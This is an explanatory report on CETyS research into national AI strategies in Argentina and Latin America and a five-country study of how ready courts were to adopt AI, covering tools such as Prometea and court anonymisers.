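# CETyS research on national AI strategies and policy in Argentina and Latin America

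## CETyS and its studies of AI policy

The Centro de Estudios en Tecnología y Sociedad (CETyS, in English the Centre for Technology and Society Studies) has been a research centre at the Universidad de San Andrés in Buenos Aires, Argentina, since 2007. ICEGOV's *CETyS*, a profile of the centre for a conference series on electronic government, lists artificial intelligence (AI) as one of many subjects, alongside internet governance, data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and digital trade. Most of the centre's research on AI policy dates from 2020 and 2021, when it produced an edited book on AI ethics and governance in Latin America and the Caribbean, ran a five-country study of whether courts were ready for AI, and funded a case study of Colombia's attempt to put ethical principles into practice. These works all examine how states that mostly import AI plan for it, use it themselves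 and set limits on it.

Carolina Aguerre, who studies the governance of the internet and of AI, edited the book and directed the courts study. She now teaches at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay and remains honorary co-director of CETyS, according to the International Institute of Communications' short biography, *Carolina Inés Aguerre Regusci*. She also sat on the expert group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI, so agreement between her research and UNESCO's standards is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be. Alexis Bustos Frati, a political scientist and associate researcher at the centre, co-directed the courts study and led its Argentine case; the study credits her under an earlier first name.

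The Tinker Foundation, a US funder of work on Latin America, paid for the courts study, and CETyS itself financed the Colombian case. Norberto Andrade, then Facebook's policy lead for AI ethics, reported in *Promoting AI ethics research in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2020) that Facebook and the Inter-American Development Bank had joined with CETyS to support GuIA.ai, an earlier project in which 19 researchers produced eight articles and a handbook. He called the research independent. The 2020 book very probably grew out of this project, since the year and themes match and at least one chapter credits fAIr LAC, the development bank's programme on responsible AI, as a collaborator. If so, a company that Latin American governments might wish to regulate helped pay for advice on how to do so. Nothing suggests that Facebook shaped a finding, but the funding matters wherever the advice concerns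 private platforms.

### The publications

*Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Aguerre, Amunategui and colleagues, 2020) is a 257-page volume on ethics, governance and policy by thirteen contributors from several countries. For example, in the chapter *El impacto de herramientas de inteligencia artificial*, the Colombian lawyers Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal (2020) set out Colombia's rules on digital government, described software that public bodies had presented as AI, and asked what legal, social and ethical problems followed from it. From an initial four tools, they chose three for close study: Watson at the national prosecutor's office, Prometea at the Constitutional Court and Sofía at the tax and customs authority. They chose these because the tools could affect citizens' fundamental rights, had attracted press interest, and helped officials to analyse or decide as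 well as automating paperwork.

The courts study followed in 2020 and 2021. CETyS's *Preparación del sector judicial para la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* collects its cases on Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay. Thirteen researchers produced them using a shared framework of six dimensions and 50 indicators. Three of the researchers, Carlos Amunátegui, Daniel Castaño and Raúl Madrid, had also contributed to the 2020 book, so the two publications are less independent of each other than they appear.

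In *The Colombian case*, also from 2021, Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio examined the Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia, a guide for the use of AI in the public sector. They presented it as an example of collaborative governance, in which public and private parties jointly define a policy's goals and the means of reaching them.

Later work has been smaller in scale. Micaela Mantegna, who had advised the courts study on AI, wrote a discussion paper, *I Am Not a Robot*, in 2022, and the centre has applied ROAM-X, a UNESCO set of indicators for assessing the state of the internet in a country, to Argentina. The most direct sequel is an essay by Bustos Frati that grew out of UdeSA's May 2023 workshop, *Generative AI and responsible digital transformation in the judicial public sector*. When her team studied Argentina, officials who wanted AI in their courts had relied on their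 own staff and equipment and on allies such as another public office or a software cooperative. ChatGPT removed the need for allies, because a judge could now learn to use AI alone. Bustos Frati argued that common standards would suffer, since the alliances had given officials a place to develop them. She proposed ethical guidelines and practical tools for judicial staff.

Aguerre and Muñoz have also worked on AI policy for other organizations. Aguerre carried out UNESCO's readiness assessment for Uruguay's AI strategy in 2024. Muñoz (2024) returned to ethical governance and the obstacles to it across the region in *Inteligencia artificial*, written for the Spanish foundation Fundación Carolina.

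Both the courts study and the Colombian paper carry a notice that the views are solely those of the authors and do not represent CETyS or any other organisation involved, which includes the Tinker Foundation. It is therefore wrong to write "CETyS concluded", even where the centre designed the project, assembled the team and published the result. A Chilean team's judgement of Chilean courts does not commit anyone in Buenos Aires or Mexico City to the same view. Aguerre and Bustos Frati, who ran the courts study, also speak for themselves in its prologue.

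Muñoz and colleagues cite "Universidad de San Andrés, 2020" for their statement that the region lacks ethical frameworks for AI, as though the university held that position. The reference is probably to the book or the handbook of that year. If so, a CETyS-financed paper bases one of its premises on an earlier CETyS publication, and a reader who finds the claim in both should count it once.

### Strategies, laws and principles

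A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals for AI in a country. Stronger strategies also assign actions, budgets and responsible bodies. Some deal mainly with research and development, while others cover every ministry, with or without separate policies for areas such as health and education. Uruguay's strategy dealt with the public administration. In the background to it, the Government of Uruguay contrasted the United States, Finland and France, which had planned for the development of AI, with Canada and Italy, which had concentrated on its use.

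A law creates duties that courts can enforce and stays in place until a legislature repeals it, whereas a new government can let its predecessor's strategy lapse without announcing it. A bill is neither a law nor a strategy. *Desafíos Regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (2025), an industry report, analysed 193 legislative initiatives in 13 jurisdictions, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia. That number is a fair measure of how much legislators want to be seen acting on AI, but not of how much AI law exists, because a bill binds nobody until it passes.

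An AI strategy is harder to distinguish from a digital agenda. A digital agenda covers all of a government's plans for information technology, such as connectivity, online services and public data, and may devote one chapter to AI or none. Colombia's 2019 policy covers both digital transformation and AI. Researchers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about how many countries in the region have an AI strategy.

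A set of ethical principles names values, such as fairness and transparency, that the people who build and use AI ought to respect. It does not need to include a timetable, budget or responsible office. Most such principles are soft law, meaning guidance that carries no legal penalty when someone ignores it. Muñoz and colleagues see three advantages in a soft-law guide: the procedures are simpler than for binding rules, the text can change as the technology does, and organisations are less afraid to use AI when they face no sanctions. But the lack of sanctions also lets an organisation adopt the vocabulary without changing its practices, a risk they discuss as "ethics washing".

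Two such international instruments recur throughout the research. One is the OECD AI Principles, non-binding standards for trustworthy AI that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy states, and other countries began adopting in 2019. Muñoz and colleagues counted 42 signatories, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru. The OECD (2022), working with the development bank CAF, later compiled an inventory of the region's strategies and compared them with its own principles.

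The other is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. It is also non-binding. UNESCO offers governments an accompanying readiness assessment, a study of a single country's laws, institutions and skills.

A readiness index ranks countries by how prepared they are to use or govern AI. A current example is the 2025 Latin American AI Index, from the UN's economic commission for the region and Chile's national AI centre. IDB's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* reproduces its scores and groups the countries by level of adoption. Chile (70.6), Brazil (67.4) and Uruguay (62.3) are classed as pioneers, while Colombia (55.8), Costa Rica (53.8), Argentina (53.0) and Peru (51.9) are in an intermediate group.

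Aguerre and Bustos Frati were critical of such rankings as a research tool. In the prologue to the CETyS courts study, they discussed the Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights and Canada's International Development Research Centre had published since 2017. They granted that a ranking can give a general picture, but objected that this one mostly combined other indices. They also objected that such indices tend to assume a single path of development, the one the largest economies took, and to place every other country further back on it. They wanted to study state preferences (what a government wants from AI and which institutions and standards it chooses) separately from state capacities (the staff, money, data and powers it has to act with). A capacity score cannot show whether a country with no AI in its courts was unable to introduce it or had decided against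 it.

The objection is weaker against an index made in Santiago by people who know the region, but it still partly applies. Less than one point separates Costa Rica from Argentina in the 2025 scores, and two countries can reach nearly the same total with quite different strengths.

### What each kind of study can establish

Reading official documents is the cheapest method and a very common one. Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal relied on it heavily for Colombian agencies. Outside CETyS, *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2021) used it to examine how the region's leading strategies treat ethics and human rights. Careful reading can establish what a government promised, when, and on what legal basis, as well as what it left out. Agencies are sometimes more candid in these documents than one would expect. Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal used the Colombian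 prosecutor's own reports to show that in 2018 its information systems were scattered and hardly communicated with one another.

The method cannot establish whether anyone spent the money or whether the software worked, and it may not settle whether the software was AI. Flórez Rojas and Vargas Leal wrote of tools that people in Colombia had called AI, and put the term in quotation marks in a heading. They chose the three tools partly because they had attracted press attention. That is sensible if the aim is to examine the cases that matter most to citizens, but it leaves out ordinary agencies with ordinary software.

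The courts study added a common structure and, in Argentina at least, interviews. Because five national teams used the same indicators, readers can compare Chile with Mexico, which would be hard to do with five separate essays. Bustos Frati and her co-author Bruno Gorgone learned from the interviews who had helped whom to introduce AI and what idea of justice the officials had in mind when they did so, which no statute or plan records.

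The study depends on its informants. Many of those in Argentina had brought AI into the courts themselves or had ties to such projects, which gave them reason to describe the work favorably. A judge who had looked at the same software and declined it would be useful to interview, but much harder to find. The five countries studied do not include Brazil, the largest in the region. The fieldwork dates from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Bustos Frati later said that one of the conditions her team had described, the need for allies to get access to AI at all, had weakened within about two years.

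*The Colombian case* has a narrower base, since it covers one country, focuses on one central document and was written by people close to that document. Armando Guío, the third author, also wrote the 2020 text that the paper cites for the framework's contents. Someone who worked on a policy knows which options were dropped and why, which outsiders seldom learn, but is poorly placed to judge the result. Muñoz and colleagues call the framework the only policy document in Latin America that describes concrete tools for applying ethical principles, citing Guío. The claim may well have been true in 2021, but testing it would require someone with no stake in the answer to review the other countries' documents. Finding out whether the tools changed anything inside Colombian agencies would require records of their use. Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that blind spots about the risks of AI remain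 and that Colombia needs to go further in practice.

Juliana Vargas Leal was also close to an institution she studied. The 2020 book's chapter on Colombia lists her as a judicial assistant at the Constitutional Court, whose use of Prometea is one of the three cases she and Flórez Rojas examined.

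## Argentina's 2019 plan and five other national strategies

Argentina published a national AI plan, the *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, in 2019, the last year of Mauricio Macri's presidency. The plan, issued by the Ministerio de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia y Tecnología, is about 240 pages long and looks ahead to 2030, by which time the government wanted Argentina to lead Latin America in AI. The government also wanted Argentines to do more than consume technology from abroad. The ministry's science secretariat coordinated the work and tied the plan to a broader digital agenda and a broader national science strategy, both of which also looked ahead to 2030.

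The secretariat began in early 2018 by surveying Argentina's researchers, companies and computers and reading other countries' strategies. Late that year it presented thirteen themes, or "strategic axes", to 85 people from government, universities, business, trade unions and other organisations. Working groups then discussed each theme twice in 2019, first to set objectives and targets and later to propose actions. The 32 meetings involved 396 people. The 85 had recommended whom to invite, so the groups were broad but drew on the contacts of people already in the field. Others could comment at an open event.

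The resulting chapters cover talent, data, supercomputing, research and development, adoption by the state, adoption by companies, effects on work, ethics and regulation, international links, an innovation laboratory and public communication. Many of the targets are numerical, including 1,500 professionals trained in AI, 50 experts brought back from abroad and ten new research laboratories. Very few have dates. The plan's summary gives years only for public sector projects, with four pilots in 2020 and ten other projects over 2020 and 2021. Most of the other targets have no deadline before 2030.

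An executive board of seven ministries and secretariats, which already ran the digital agenda, was responsible for the plan. It was to draw up annual plans and report to a council of three ministers. The director of the innovation laboratory would coordinate the work, advised by a scientific committee and a second committee of unions, companies and civil society. The division of labour was not quite settled. The ministry made the board responsible for carrying out the annual plan, but described the laboratory's director as responsible for implementing the national plan. The laboratory did not yet exist, and launching it was one of the plan's targets. Officials had also left detailed operational planning until after the president approved the document by decree.

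### The supercomputing centre

Argentina's 2019 plan included a commitment to a supercomputing centre for AI. The country's national network for high-performance computing had 26 member centres with 48 large machines, many of them in Buenos Aires and the centre of the country. Researchers asked for more computing time than the network offered, yet up to 42% of its capacity stood idle. The ministry linked the idle capacity partly to the age of the machines, which become obsolete after about five years.

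The objective was to provide the computing power that AI research needed. The target was one centre that could perform two thousand trillion calculations a second (two petaflops) at single precision, a standard level of numerical accuracy. To reach it, the government would buy equipment, connect it to the national network and combine it with cloud computing on a public platform for researchers, small companies and universities. The science secretariat was in charge and shared responsibility with the modernisation secretariat, the computing network and CONICET, the national research council.

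The problem, objective, action and responsible body fit together, but the chapter's text gives neither a cost for the centre nor an opening date. The secretariat had asked for a line in the 2020 budget bill to fund the plan's implementation and further planning, but this might not have covered a computer. In any case, Congress never passed a 2020 budget, and the next government extended the 2019 one.

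The indicators have a different weakness. They include the computing power available in the country, the power available per CONICET researcher in AI-related fields, and unmet demand. These are sensible measures, but most would improve if a university bought a machine with its own money. The next government bought Clementina XXI, a supercomputer far more powerful than two petaflops, and installed it at the national weather service in 2023. This raised the country's computing power, as the plan had intended, but Clementina is a general scientific machine, not the dedicated AI centre the plan had promised. It could count as partial fulfilment under the indicator, but not under the target.

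### After December 2019

Under Macri, the ministry had listed dependence on an approved budget as a weakness and discontinuity of public policy as a threat in the plan's chapter on communication. Alberto Fernández, who had defeated Macri in the October election, took office in December 2019.

Scrollini, Cervantes and Mariscal (2021) reviewed AI policy in eleven Latin American countries in *En busca de rumbo*. Citing the Inter-American Development Bank, they reported that Argentina's new government gave the plan the status of a "reference document". They found no evidence that anyone was implementing it. Officials could consult it, but it gave them no instructions or money. The plan's entry in the OECD's international catalogue of AI policies, *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, records that nobody has evaluated it.

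The lack of evidence does not prove that nothing happened, since a university could have opened an AI degree that met one of the targets without anyone crediting the plan. But the yearly plans and reports to ministers that the plan called for should have left records, so the lack of evidence is a stronger sign that they were never produced.

The reason the plan lapsed is also unclear. The Fernández government may have wanted something else from AI, or it may have wanted much the same but lacked the means, with a debt crisis under way and a pandemic three months away. Aguerre and Bustos Frati drew this distinction between state preferences and state capacities in the courts study, and the label "reference document" fits either explanation. The government still did some work on AI policy. In June 2023 its information technology office issued non-binding recommendations on trustworthy AI for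 public bodies, which were much narrower than the plan.

### Investment and deregulation under Milei

Javier Milei, president since December 2023, has treated AI mainly as a way to attract foreign investment. Garcia Taboada (2025), in *Announcement of the strategic plan for Argentina in AI and nuclear energy*, summarised the speech of 10 December 2024 in which Milei set out the aim of making Argentina one of the world's four AI hubs. The foreign ministry's *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial* (Cancillería, 2026) based the case for a hub partly on skilled people and a strong education and science system, much the same assets that Macri's officials had named.

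The two governments differ most over infrastructure and regulation. In 2019 the ministry argued that AI suited Argentina partly because it did not require large investments in complex infrastructure. Milei's government has sought such investments. Its Súper RIGI bill offers tax, customs and foreign-exchange incentives for projects worth more than US$1 billion in new industries. The lower house passed it in June 2026 by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026).

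The bill met more resistance in the Senate. Perfil's *Súper RIGI* (2026) reported on 1 September that the government had accepted opposition changes on domestic suppliers and power generation for large data centres. It was still negotiating over energy, and a debate was planned for 10 September. On the same day, Ybarra (2026), in *Patricia Bullrich encuentra obstáculos en el Senado*, expected the amended bill to return to the lower house.

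Before the bill reached the Senate, civil society groups had objected in a position paper, AADEAA's *Debate Super RIGI posicionamiento de la sociedad civil* (2026), that it contained no environmental conditions and no binding links to local production. They also wanted an assessment of "additionality", meaning whether the incentives would bring in investment that would not have come anyway. That is probably the most important question about the policy, because a tax break for a data centre that a company would have built regardless costs the state money without bringing in new investment.

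In a June 2026 *Financial Times* article, Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, promised to keep AI unregulated and proposed a "non-human corporation", a company that AI agents or robots would run entirely. The Buenos Aires Times covered the article in *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) and noted criticism from academics and civil society groups that Argentina still had no comprehensive framework for data protection, transparency and liability in AI.

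A government bill to replace the 1972 companies law would create a legal form for companies without human managers. The journalist Mauro Muñoz (2026) listed objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Senators resumed work on the stalled bill in committee in August, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026). Despite the promise to leave AI unregulated, the proposal involves a good deal of new law, since a company without human managers needs rules on who pays when it causes harm.

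Some legislators want different rules. DataGénero's *Regulacion de la IA en Argentina 2025* (2025) lists at least eight bills, on subjects from AI in schools to a federal AI council. The Cámara de Diputados bill *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) would set safeguards for AI in the national government, including human supervision. Another proposal in the Cámara de Diputados (2026) is a request for the executive to explain its announcements about "digital twins", computer models on which officials could test public policies.

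Meanwhile, public bodies have continued to adopt AI. The OECD catalogue lists a national guide to writing prompts for AI systems, training for more than 600 public employees, and an assistant called MIA, built on Meta's Llama 4 model, inside the national government's chatbot. It also lists initiatives by the provinces of Córdoba and Buenos Aires and the municipality of Escobar. Even together with the investment bills, these separate projects do not replace a plan that assigns targets and responsibilities across government.

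### Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay

The other five countries produced their first AI strategies between 2018 and 2021. The table lists each country's first document, as Scrollini and colleagues described it, and what came later.

| Country | First document | Scope | Later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2019 | Whole economy and state | "Reference document" after the change of government; investment incentives and deregulation under Milei |
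| Brazil | April 2021 | Research, public administration, industry and public security | Brazilian AI Plan for 2024 to 2028 |
| Chile | October 2021 | Research, innovation and effects on society | Updated policy, 2024 |
| Colombia | 2019 | Digital transformation, with AI as one part | Separate AI policy, February 2025, running to 2030 |
| Mexico | 2018 | Principles and an impact guide for the federal administration | Abandoned after the change of government; an alliance formed in the Senate proposed a national agenda in 2024 |
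| Uruguay | 2019 | Public administration | National AI strategy for 2024 to 2030 |

All six governments consulted people outside the state, though on different scales. Brazil's interministerial working group had more than 700 participants. Chile's president commissioned a policy in August 2019, and the science ministry took over two years to produce it. The policy had about 70 priority actions and 180 initiatives for 2021 to 2030. Scrollini and colleagues judged that most of the region's processes had not been fully successful, because a consultation achieves little unless the government later explains what it did with the answers.

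There is much less information on funding. Of the five, the research gives a total only for Colombia, an estimated 121,619 million pesos (roughly US$35 million at the time) for its whole digital policy, not just AI. Later plans have been larger. Brazil announced about 23 billion reais (some US$4 billion) over five years in its 2024 plan, and Colombia announced about 479,000 million pesos in its 2025 policy. These announced totals may include existing programmes.

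The governments of Argentina and Mexico published their strategies late in a presidential term and then handed power to opponents, as did Uruguay's in 2019 and Chile's in 2021. The strategies failed in Argentina and Mexico, but Uruguay's continued under the next government, and its digital government agency, AGESIC, reported in 2021 that it had carried out 70% of the strategy. Chile's next government updated the policy it had inherited, so timing alone does not explain the two failures.

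A better explanation may be that an existing agency was already responsible for the work. AGESIC existed before Uruguay's strategy and would have worked on digital government without it, whereas Argentina's plan relied on a laboratory that no one had set up. Mexico's 2018 measures are evidence against the related idea that modest strategies last longer, because they were also limited to the public administration and disappeared anyway. Six countries are too few to separate these causes. Brazil and Colombia complicate the comparison further because AI policy there outlasted any particular strategy, as new governments eventually replaced the old documents with more expensive ones.

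### How researchers read the strategies

CETyS did this research while most of these documents were new or unfinished. When Aguerre wrote about national strategies and data governance for the 2020 book, Brazil, Chile and Peru had not yet published their strategies. That left Colombia's mixed digital policy, Uruguay's strategy for its own administration, and the Argentine and Mexican efforts, which new governments had already set aside. Generalisations about the region from that year therefore rest on a small sample.

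The courts study has a similar problem with dates. Its Chilean team reported that Chile had no official AI strategy. This was true when they wrote it, but the government published its AI policy a few months later, in October 2021, so the finding is accurate only when quoted with its date. Even at the time, the lack of an official strategy was not good evidence that Chile had little interest in AI, because the science ministry had been preparing the policy since 2019.

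Scrollini and colleagues, writing in November 2021, could take account of the newer documents but still concluded that the region had no agreed idea of what an AI strategy was. Some governments claimed to have one when they had only a list of broad goals. The confusion is evident in their own report, which cites a 2020 Inter-American Development Bank study that credited twelve countries with AI strategies, although the report's country reviews found that four of the twelve had none. Costa Rica, Ecuador and Paraguay had digital agendas or plans instead, and Mexico had dropped its strategy.

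Their second conclusion, that the region lacked a common direction, is more debatable. They noted that the strategies differed in focus, structure and aims, and that governments met in several international forums without coordinating their work. The evidence for weak coordination is fair, but different aims are not necessarily a problem, since Uruguay may have had good reasons to want AI for its public services and leave industrial policy aside. Scrollini and colleagues partly accepted this. They thought a government could reasonably give AI low priority and concentrate on limiting harm, as long as it did not ignore the technology.

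The 2021 *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez's study of ethics and human rights, covered the same six countries. Argentina's plan offers much to compare because the ministry promised an AI ethics committee, guidelines based on human rights, and a national observatory that would audit public policies and systems using AI. The plan's text does not show whether the committee ever met.

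Even careful readers can mistake a planned measure for a completed one. Scrollini and colleagues credited Argentina's plan with creating the national committee on ethics in science and technology, but the ethics body in the plan's summary of targets is a new AI committee that the government had not yet formed. Uruguay's 70% figure also calls for caution, because AGESIC was reporting on its own strategy, and a published guide can count as progress before anyone uses it. To find out more, a researcher would need spending records, procurement contracts and interviews with the staff responsible for the work.

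## Case studies of whether courts were ready for AI

When the courts study began in 2020, researchers had several ways to rank governments on AI but none designed for judiciaries. Aguerre and Bustos Frati were critical of such rankings and did not want to produce another.

The CETyS chapter on Argentina, by Bustos Frati and Gorgone, contains a good example of how a ranking can mislead. In the 2020 Government AI Readiness Index, Argentina came 53rd of 172 countries and fourth in its region. It scored 100 out of 100 for "vision" because it had published a national AI plan, but only 35 for human capital and 37 for innovation capacity. These scores suggest that the state knew what it wanted from AI but lacked the people to deliver it. In the courts, Bustos Frati and Gorgone found nearly the opposite. A few officials had built AI tools with no national policy behind them. The low scores may still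 be right, since a country can have a few capable people in its richest city and a weak national average. The score for vision is harder to defend, because the plan had already lapsed when the index was compiled.

### The framework

Researchers from all five countries designed the framework in three days of online debate between August and October 2020. The table gives an example from each of the framework's six dimensions.

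| Dimension | Example of what the teams looked for |
|---|---|
| Position in international indices | The country's rank for open government data |
| Laws, strategies and standards | Whether the country had joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty |
| Governance of court modernisation | Who manages judicial data and statistics |
| Capacities | Whether official training for judges and staff covers AI |
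| Conditions for using AI | Whether projects have measures of success, and who answers for errors |
| AI as an opportunity | Which judicial tasks people should keep for themselves |

The indices therefore remained only as background. The last two dimensions cover much of what a ranking leaves out, including the values officials brought to AI and the ideas of justice behind their projects.

The teams wrote their reports between November 2020 and May 2021 and discussed drafts at two workshops in April. At least two researchers from other teams commented on each report. Teams could adapt the framework to their countries if they kept its main elements and explained the changes, so Aguerre and Bustos Frati did not present the result as a comparative study. They were right to be cautious, because the teams disagree even on simple indicators. The Argentine team reported that Chile ranked 42nd in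 the world in the 2020 Network Readiness Index, ahead of Uruguay, while the Chilean team reported that it ranked 50th, behind Uruguay. The CETyS reports are a reasonable guide to whether a country's courts used AI at all, but they are not reliable enough for finer comparisons.

### Argentina

Bustos Frati and Gorgone looked for "effective initiatives", meaning work by a court or other public judicial body that had led to the use of at least one module built on an AI technique. They found at least four, all in the city of Buenos Aires, which has its own judiciary. Two were in courts 10 and 13 of the city's 31 courts for crimes and minor offences. Another was in the city judiciary's statistics office, and the fourth was Prometea, a programme in the city's public prosecutor's office.

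The total counts organisations, not software. The statistics office wrote the program that court 13 uses, so the four initiatives come down to two anonymisation tools and Prometea. (The chapter's conclusion names court 10 as the office's partner, but the detailed account makes clear that it was court 13.)

An anonymisation tool removes personal details from a ruling so that the court can publish it. It combines BERT, a language model that can recognise names from their context, with fixed patterns for simpler items. A user uploads a document to a web page and gets back an anonymised version in seconds. Three people in the statistics office wrote the program without outside consultants and made the code open source.

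Court 10 met Cambá, a software cooperative, through a hackathon in December 2019, and their joint project won a grant from ILDA, a Latin American open data organisation. Their tool also combines a neural network with fixed rules, and staff can correct what it has marked. The tool was still a prototype during the research but was running by the time the chapter appeared.

Two courts of the same type in the same city thus had separate anonymisers. Juan Corvalán, the deputy prosecutor behind Prometea, saw no harm in this. He told the CETyS researchers that the courts needed hundreds of anonymisers and could build them in different ways. His argument would be more persuasive if the courts had a common way to compare the results, because one missed name can expose a victim. Bustos Frati and Gorgone found no national measures of how well AI performed in the courts.

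Prometea dates from 2017. Corvalán recalled that large technology firms had quoted US$100,000 for a prototype, so his office had a developer on its own staff build the first version for 33,000 pesos (roughly US$2,000 at the time). It began as an expert system, software that follows rules written by people, and drafted legal opinions in court claims over housing. It later gained two predictive modules, one for housing and another for labour rights and procedural questions. By 2021 it had a director, two programmers and two data scientists, and it was the only one of the four initiatives to have become settled policy within its institution.

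The CETyS study offers limited evidence that Prometea was the success the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank had both called it. Bustos Frati and Gorgone relied on Corvalán and on Julián Palumbo, who ran the prosecutor's AI area, and did not obtain the technical specifications of the predictive modules. Corvalán reported accuracy above 90% with small data sets. He also directed IALAB, the University of Buenos Aires laboratory that developed Prometea with his office and had signed agreements with foreign courts on the basis of Prometea. He said the plan from the start was to create a success story and sell it around the world.

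The researchers left out two other IALAB projects, in Morón and Corrientes, because they had no testimony from the judges who used them. Requiring such testimony is sensible, but Prometea met the requirement only because its developers and users worked in the same office.

Some of the largest reported savings came from software without machine learning. According to IALAB, a tax court in Mendoza received 900 debt certificates a day, enough to occupy ten people. An expert system cut the checking to five minutes. In the province of Buenos Aires, officials were testing Experticia, a decision tree, on parole cases. It records each step and always gives the same result for the same answers. For routine work, such a system may well be a better choice than AI, and choosing one does not make a court less ready for AI.

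The interviews also showed that officials wanted different things from the technology. The two courts and the statistics office linked anonymisation to "open justice", in which courts publish their decisions and account for their work. Corvalán spoke of "augmented" intelligence, which would take over routine tasks and free staff for harder ones.

Valeria Quiroga, who headed the statistics office, gave one reason some courts might want neither. Tax enforcement made up 90% of the work of the city's administrative and tax courts, and she thought software could automate all of it, but admitting this would put the courts' existence in question.

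### Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay

Chile's courts had laid much of the groundwork for AI, but the Chilean team in the CETyS study found no automation. A 2016 law made court proceedings electronic, and civil cases continued with little disruption during the pandemic. The judiciary had also bought licences for IBM's Watson software, and the Supreme Court had signed an agreement with ten universities to build an AI search tool for its case law.

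The Argentine interviewees disagreed about where courts should start. Héctor Chayer, a former justice ministry official, held that courts needed a reasonable electronic case file before they talked about AI, while Corvalán wanted to start with AI. Chile's experience shows that digitisation does not lead to AI by itself, and small projects can begin without a uniform system, as they did in Argentina. Chayer may still be right about larger projects, because a tool for a whole country's courts needs files it can read.

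Colombia had gone furthest in using AI, and Daniel Castaño's report on the country described systems in its national institutions. PretorIA, which grew out of Prometea, helps the Constitutional Court sort *tutelas*, petitions to protect fundamental rights, and choose which to review. Siarelis, at the Superintendence of Companies, lets users explore how a company dispute might be resolved. Fiscal Watson, at the national prosecutor's office, links criminal cases by searching unstructured records.

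Castaño wanted to limit automation to mechanical, repetitive tasks where an error would not endanger fundamental rights. It is debatable whether sorting *tutelas* falls within that limit. The judges still decide, but they could miss a petition that the software misclassifies.

The Mexican team found no AI in the courts at any level, and earlier legal expert systems were no longer in use. State judiciaries varied greatly in size, organisation and data. Some had developed their own digital signatures while others were adopting the federal one, and many local electronic files did little more than store and display documents. The team concentrated on the federal level, so it could easily have missed an AI tool in a single local court, and two of Argentina's four initiatives were in individual city courts.

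The researchers described Uruguay as progressing at "two speeds". Government agencies adopted new technology fairly quickly, while the courts moved slowly and had no complete electronic case file. The judiciary's case-law department had begun an anonymisation trial with the engineering faculty of the Universidad de la República, but no final results were available.

Aguerre and Bustos Frati found the same difference in pace in all five countries, which the national reports generally attributed to opaque judicial practice, weaker public scrutiny and judges' resistance to change. None of the countries had a law specifically on AI or an AI strategy for its courts, although Colombia had a digital strategy for the judiciary. Researchers broadly agreed that courts could automate routine tasks but should leave the interpretation of complex cases to people.

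The prologue to the CETyS study also concludes that alliances help courts adopt AI, since the systems in both Argentina and Colombia came out of alliances. An alliance may help a court with little money get started, but it does not guarantee a working system, as courts in Chile and Uruguay also had agreements with universities but had no AI in use.

### The 2025 regional index

Country rankings have multiplied since the study. *Tendencias de la IA en LAC*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists indices from Stanford University, Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund, along with the Latin American AI Index (ILIA). The 2025 edition covers 19 countries with more than 100 sub-indicators. ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* groups these into three dimensions: enabling factors, such as infrastructure and skilled people; research, development and adoption; and governance. In the Spanish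 edition, CEPAL's *ILIA 2025*, the governance dimension covers vision and institutions, international links, and regulation.

ILIA partly answers the objections of Aguerre and Bustos Frati, since it compares countries with their neighbours instead of with the United States or Finland. ECLAC used it to identify gaps in talent, investment and public policy, and knowing about these gaps is more useful to a government than knowing its rank.

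However, the ranking almost reverses the pattern in the courts study. Chile and Uruguay are among the pioneers, the countries with more than 60 points, while Colombia and Argentina are in the group below. In 2021, Colombia and Argentina had AI in judicial bodies, but Chile and Uruguay did not.

This does not make the index wrong, because the two sets of results are four years apart, ILIA scores whole countries, and using AI in a court is not an achievement in itself. But a national score cannot show the state of one branch of government, or whether Chile's judges were careful or merely slow. On state preferences, ILIA is therefore more an example of what the critique describes than a rebuttal of it.

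### The capacity to control AI

Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to set rules for AI, check whether systems follow them and act when they do not. The courts study was mainly about adopting AI, but it also contains a good deal of evidence on regulatory capacity, especially for Argentina.

No national body in Argentina had both the resources and the sense of urgency to lead. According to the researchers' sources, the Supreme Court was not working on AI and could not do so in the medium term. It produced no statistics of its own except those of its office for women, and its division of responsibilities with the council that helps run the federal courts was unclear. Bustos Frati and Gorgone thought a federation of provincial high courts could take on part of the role, but the province of Buenos Aires, the country's largest jurisdiction, was not a member.

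Shortages of money and staff slowed adoption and may also have reduced scrutiny, because officials built their tools with small grants and their own teams' time and did not need a national budget. The teams were so small that if two or three people left the statistics office, the city could lose those who understood its anonymiser. Training in AI and law was limited, and some courses lasted two months at most.

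Data management had advanced further. A national agreement had brought 52 judicial institutions into a shared system for publishing statistics, although many provincial records were still on paper. The system also led to a dispute over privacy when the justice ministry asked the provinces for a "quasi-identifier" that would let it follow people through the data. Sandra Elena, who ran the ministry's open justice programme, believed this would allow smarter policy on certain crimes. Quiroga objected that someone could combine it with other data to profile individuals. The ministry gave way and accepted anonymised data. Officials identified the risk and changed the policy through argument between institutions, without a standard procedure.

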